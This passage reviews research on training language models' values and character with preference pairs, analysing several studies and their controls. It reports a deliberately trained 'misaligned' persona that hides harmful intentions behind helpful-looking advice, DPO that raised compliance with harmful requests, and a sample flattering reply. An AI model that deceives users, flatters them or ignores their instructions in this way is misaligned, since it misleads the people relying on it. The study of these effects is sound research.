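This DPO stage was meant to improve general quality, and it used the kind of pairs delta learning recommends, along with pairs ranked by a judge. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that DPO on Olmo's open preference data made a Llama model comply with harmful requests more often. Ordinary preference pairs can therefore change a model's values, in these cases in a direction nobody intended.

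Most of the change across the 265 values comes from a lower tendency to refuse, according to a summary by MATS, the fellowship programme behind the Olmo research. For many values in the test, the answer that best expresses the value is a refusal, such as declining to copy something to protect intellectual property. A model that refuses less will therefore score lower on all of these values at once. When the researchers wrote new queries that don't call for refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together, so refusing less may be part of a wider change.

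### Whether a stance is a good measure of values

Political stances are useful for testing the worry about high-contrast pairs because they are largely independent of surface competence. A model can write equally well for or against the death penalty, so learning to finish sentences or use headings shouldn't change its score. Open questions are also closer to how people use models than multiple-choice questionnaires are.

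The labels can be badly wrong, however. One of the 11 topics is racism, and GPT-4o judged whether an answer "supports the given topic". Llama's measured support for racism rose by 0.18 after DPO on pairs whose chosen responses opposed racism, and fell by 0.07 after DPO on pairs whose chosen responses supported it. GPT-4o was probably counting answers that support the fight against racism as support for the topic.

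The topic of family values has a similar problem. Bhatia and colleagues defined support as a preference for diverse families and opposition as a preference for traditional ones, but the judge was given only the phrase "family and relationship values". A defence of the traditional family could easily count as support for "family and relationship values". With the opposing pairs, measured support rose by 0.18 and measured opposition rose by 0.20. Leaving out these two topics raises Llama's average DPO shifts to 0.49 for the supporting pairs and 0.56 for the opposing ones, so the main result still holds. Agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini doesn't rule out the problem, because both judges were given the same ambiguous phrase.

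The neutral category is a bigger difficulty because it combines refusals with balanced answers, which people treat very differently. In PRISM, people marked down answers that contained a definite opinion, but they marked down refusals even more. A developer who wants a model to set out both sides of the abortion debate is also aiming at a value, even-handedness, but on this scale success would look the same as a refusal to discuss abortion.

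Many values that developers care about are not positions on public controversies. Arora, Schluter and colleagues, in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, treat helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as values, and warn that instilling one can change a model's behaviour on another. Two models could both support action on climate change while one admits its mistakes and the other hides them. A model could also become more honest without changing its answers to the 550 questions.

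A small drift in stances is therefore good evidence that a model's political positions changed little, but only weak evidence about its other values. A more informative test would count refusals separately from balanced answers and score stances only in answers that engage with the question. It would also examine how the model acts on its values, such as whether it tells a user that their business plan has a serious flaw. Researchers could start with Bhatia and colleagues' pairs of opposing answers and check whether a model that DPO had pushed towards one side of the immigration debate also became less willing to report facts that favour the other.

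## Pairs written to differ in character

Bhatia and colleagues showed that pairs of opposing answers can change a model's stance on a topic, but developers often want to shape its character more broadly. A model's character is the manner and apparent values it shows on any topic, such as whether it is blunt, warm or flattering. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models' characters but haven't published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of such a method in *Open Character Training*. In each of their pairs, the chosen response comes from a teacher model instructed to show a particular character, and the rejected one comes from the model being trained, without those instructions.

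### From a list of traits to a trained model

The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", which comes from the humorous persona's constitution. Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas. Eight mostly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are more about values. The "flourishing" persona is candid and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides harmful intentions behind advice that looks helpful.

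They wrote five prompts by hand for each statement and used Llama-3.3-70B to extend these to 50, or about 500 per persona. They also added prompts from LIMA, a small set of general instructions. Many of the prompts have no obvious connection to the trait. For example, one for the misaligned persona is just a request for a clever PlayStation username.

The teacher is GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model from another family. Its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) gives it a name, lists the traits word for word and tells it not to reveal them. GLM reasons before it answers, and its reasoning starts with a prewritten opening that makes it go over its traits first. The training data leave out the system prompt and the reasoning. The students, or models in training, are the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

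The training loss adds two terms to the one for DPO:

loss = DPO loss + 0.1 · (SFT loss on the chosen response) + λ · KL

KL is the divergence between the model's next-token predictions and the reference model's, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The SFT term discourages the model from merely suppressing the rejected response, but it also trains it to imitate everything about GLM's answers, including habits unrelated to the persona.

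A second stage, called introspection, trains the model on its own transcripts rather than on pairs. The DPO-trained model answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, for example by writing a diary entry or a biography. In one biography, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The DPO-trained model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts completes the training.

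### Does the character hold?

Asking a model to describe its own character is unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits it adopts when given a choice. In a system prompt, they gave the model two of 144 one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and GLM-4.5-Air judged which trait it had picked. They used 25,000 such answers to calculate an Elo score for each trait, as in chess ratings.

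The flourishing and loving constitutions both made Llama less inclined to be arrogant, and the flourishing one also moved it towards ethics and away from flattery. The misaligned constitution had roughly the opposite effect. The loving constitution also made the three students' trait rankings much more alike, raising their average correlation from 0.44 before training to 0.87. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the persona. But all three students learned from GLM, so they may partly have converged on GLM's own preferences.

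To test the character, they added one of eight instructions, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you," to 500 new prompts. A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each answer belonged to. They compared their method with putting the constitution in the student's system prompt without any training, and with activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with the persona. Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The full method did best on average, ahead of DPO alone.

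This test rewards some behaviour that users wouldn't want. Another of the eight instructions is "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A model that stays sarcastic after that request has a robust character but has ignored a reasonable instruction. None of the benchmarks in the study measures instruction-following.

In another test, the untrained student gives the first answer, the user writes "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on the second answer. A score of 1 would mean that the classifier identified every persona correctly. The win rates come from GLM-4.5-Air, which compared pairs of answers for coherence.

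| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after an out-of-character answer, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after an out-of-character answer, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full method more coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Full method more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Full method more coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

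Training on the pairs alone therefore keeps a model in character fairly well, and introspection improves this considerably. The coherence results are harder to interpret because GLM is both the judge and the teacher. It may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which the trained models, unlike the prompted ones, have learned to write. This bias can't easily explain the advantage over models trained with DPO alone, since they learned from GLM too.

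Maiya and colleagues also ran five benchmarks on the three value-related personas and reported notable losses only for the misaligned one. On MMLU, Llama fell from 67.4 to 53.9 with the misaligned constitution, but only to 64.1 with the flourishing one and 65.3 with the loving one. The misaligned constitution includes giving plausible but misleading information, so the model's wrong answers may partly reflect the character it learned. Qwen is an exception, because its TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing constitution and 47.4 with the loving one, far more than the standard error of 1.2. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than 10 points with both.

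### Learning the character or the teacher's manner

GLM would write differently from the students even without a constitution, so the pairs differ both because of the constitution and because different models wrote them. Wang and colleagues' models did badly on safety after training on pairs that contrasted a stronger model's answers with their own, possibly because they learned a surface cue, and the same could happen here.

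The examples Maiya and colleagues print suggest that some general manner did carry over. In seven of the 11, the original Llama answers with a numbered list and bold text, while the model after DPO answers in plain paragraphs. This happens for personas as different as sarcastic, loving and misaligned. Writing in plain paragraphs may be GLM's habit, or the system prompt may make any persona more conversational.

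The contrast in character can also be small. When a user writes that their grandfather is dying, the original Llama expresses sympathy and lists seven suggestions. After DPO for the loving persona, the model expresses sympathy and offers to listen. If the training pairs look like this, both responses in a pair are kind, and much of the difference is in layout and the amount of advice.

The persona classifier's results are the best evidence that the models learned more than GLM's general manner. GLM was the teacher for all 11 personas, so if the models had learned only its manner, the classifier would identify the right persona about one time in 11. A shared manner also can't explain why trait preferences changed in opposite directions under the loving and misaligned constitutions. Comparisons of models before and after training, such as the benchmark scores, don't separate the effect of GLM's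 manner from that of the persona.

However, the classifier could recognise many personas by surface features such as rhymes and constant apologies. Maiya and colleagues say the training changes manner more than content. For example, when a user asks where to buy steroids, five differently trained Llama models all decline, each in its own voice. The misaligned persona gives better evidence of a change in values. When asked how to assert control in a relationship, the original Llama recommends respect and compromise, whereas the model after DPO replies that the user's partner should adapt.

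The missing control is GLM without the constitution. Using its ordinary answers as the chosen responses would show how much a student changes just from learning GLM's manner. Pairing them as rejected responses with GLM's in-character answers would remove most of the difference in general manner. The student could also be its own teacher, with the constitution in its system prompt. The LessWrong post *a list of research directions in character training* treats the choice between self-teaching and a stronger teacher as an open question.

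*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) came close to running these controls, though without preference pairs. In its method, the student writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the same model with a constitution in its system prompt gives a probability for each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. The target character is moderately cautious with its own resources. It would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

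They also trained on control constitutions. Two describe a different attitude to risk, and a third describes someone who looks after a small town's mineral collection. The table shows how often Gemma-4-12B made the choice that fits the target character, averaged over three sets of gambles. They adapted the two risk controls from the cautious constitution in the table.

| Constitution | Choices that fit the target |
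|---|---|
| None (before training) | 9.7% |
| Cautious | 80.8% |
| Minerals | 22.2% |
| Risk-neutral | 13.0% |
| Risk-seeking | 3.7% |

The minerals persona has no connection with gambling, yet it raised the rate by 12.5 points, about a sixth of the gain from the cautious constitution. So part of the effect came from training on any persona, but most of it came from the described character. The method worked less well on Qwen3.5-9B, where the cautious constitution raised the rate only from 44.3 to 50.3 per cent and the minerals persona barely changed it, to 44.5 per cent.

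Dhoot and colleagues also trained models with DPO on 600 pairs of worked answers to gambles, one cautious and one risk-neutral. These pairs isolate a value much better than GLM's answers do. But when the models had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing between fixed options, they often reused the answer template from training and put the whole budget on the gamble. A value may therefore fail to carry over to a new kind of task even when both answers in each pair come from the same source.

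### Expert answers against unacceptable ones

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) also started from written principles, but people wrote most of the chosen responses. Seven experts spent about a year building a dataset based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. The principles cover reasoning as well as conclusions. For instance, a response should distinguish scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement.

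An expert entered a question, read answers from three models side by side and marked each as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The team kept only questions with at least one unacceptable answer, and the experts then wrote, edited or approved a better answer. Each unacceptable answer became the rejected response in a pair. This produced 5,386 pairs from 2,243 questions. The chosen response is an expert's in 91 per cent of the pairs and a model's answer that an expert had accepted in the rest.

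The rejected responses are therefore real attempts at questions that models handle badly. Sencar and colleagues don't count how many were evasive, wrong or broken. When the experts later reviewed the trained models' answers, they complained that some were fluent and factually sound but avoided the moral question. A rejected response like that would look competent but still fail by the standard the developers care about.

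The source of a response is a strong cue here too. A model that always recognised the experts' writing would predict the label correctly in about 95 per cent of pairs, even if it guessed on the 9 per cent in which models wrote both responses.

To test the data, Sencar and colleagues added it to an existing training recipe for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained one model without the new data, one with the experts' SFT examples, and one with both the examples and the pairs. Three senior experts compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote which.

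| First model | Second model | First wins | Second wins | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | SFT examples | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| No new data | SFT examples and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT examples | SFT examples and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The SFT examples made a clear difference, but the further gain from the pairs could be due to chance (p = 0.166). The pairs may have added little because most of them reuse experts' answers that the model had already learned to imitate, so the rejected responses were the main new information. Dilution is a less likely reason, since the pairs made up 2.8 per cent of all the preference data, while the 2,782 SFT examples made up only about 0.1 per cent of the SFT data.

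The comparison was also too noisy to rule out a useful effect. On the last row, the experts' agreement was 0.036 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length complicates the first result, since answers averaged 340 words with the SFT examples and 152 without them, and longer answers tended to win. The experts' principles call for context, so some of the extra length was intended. No model was trained on the pairs alone, so the results don't show what the pairs can teach without the SFT examples. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

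### One prompt with three rejected responses

Suppose a developer wants a model that tells people hard truths kindly. A user has finished a first novel, has two months' savings and plans to resign on Friday to write full time. The chosen response is:

"Congratulations on finishing your novel! I'd hold off on resigning, though. First novels rarely pay enough to live on, and two months' savings may run out before a publisher replies. Could you go part-time instead?"

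| Rejected response | Text |
|---|---|
| Cut off | "Congratulations on finishing your novel! I'd hold off on" |
| Competent but out of character | "Resignation is inadvisable. 1. First novels rarely provide a living income. 2. Publishers may take longer than two months to reply. Consider part-time work." |
| Opposed in values | "Congratulations on finishing your novel! I'd resign with confidence, too. Talent like yours always finds a publisher, and two months' savings will be plenty to start with. Why not tell your boss today?" |

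The cut-off response has the same opening as the chosen one, including the honest "I'd hold off on", so the contrast teaches the model to finish the answer but not whether to be honest. The SFT term in Maiya and colleagues' loss would still make the whole chosen response more likely, so the model could learn some honesty by imitation, but the contrast would add almost nothing to that. A judge of general quality would probably score the cut-off response lowest of the three, so selecting pairs by rating gap would favour the pair that teaches least about character.

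The out-of-character response gives the same honest advice as the chosen one, so the pair contains little information about honesty. It could teach the model to congratulate the user, or just to avoid numbered lists. It would be a good pair for a developer who only wanted more warmth, provided that other pairs varied the layout.

The flattering response matches the chosen one in warmth, layout and approximate length. The two diverge after "I'd", where one advises waiting and the other advises resigning, so the update directly affects whether the model tells the user something unwelcome. But if every chosen response in the dataset discourages the user, the model could learn general pessimism instead, since that would lower the loss just as well as honesty. The developer could add a pair in which the same writer has a signed contract and two years' savings, with an encouraging response as chosen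 and a needlessly gloomy one as rejected. To get both pairs right, the model would have to base its advice on the user's circumstances rather than always advise waiting.
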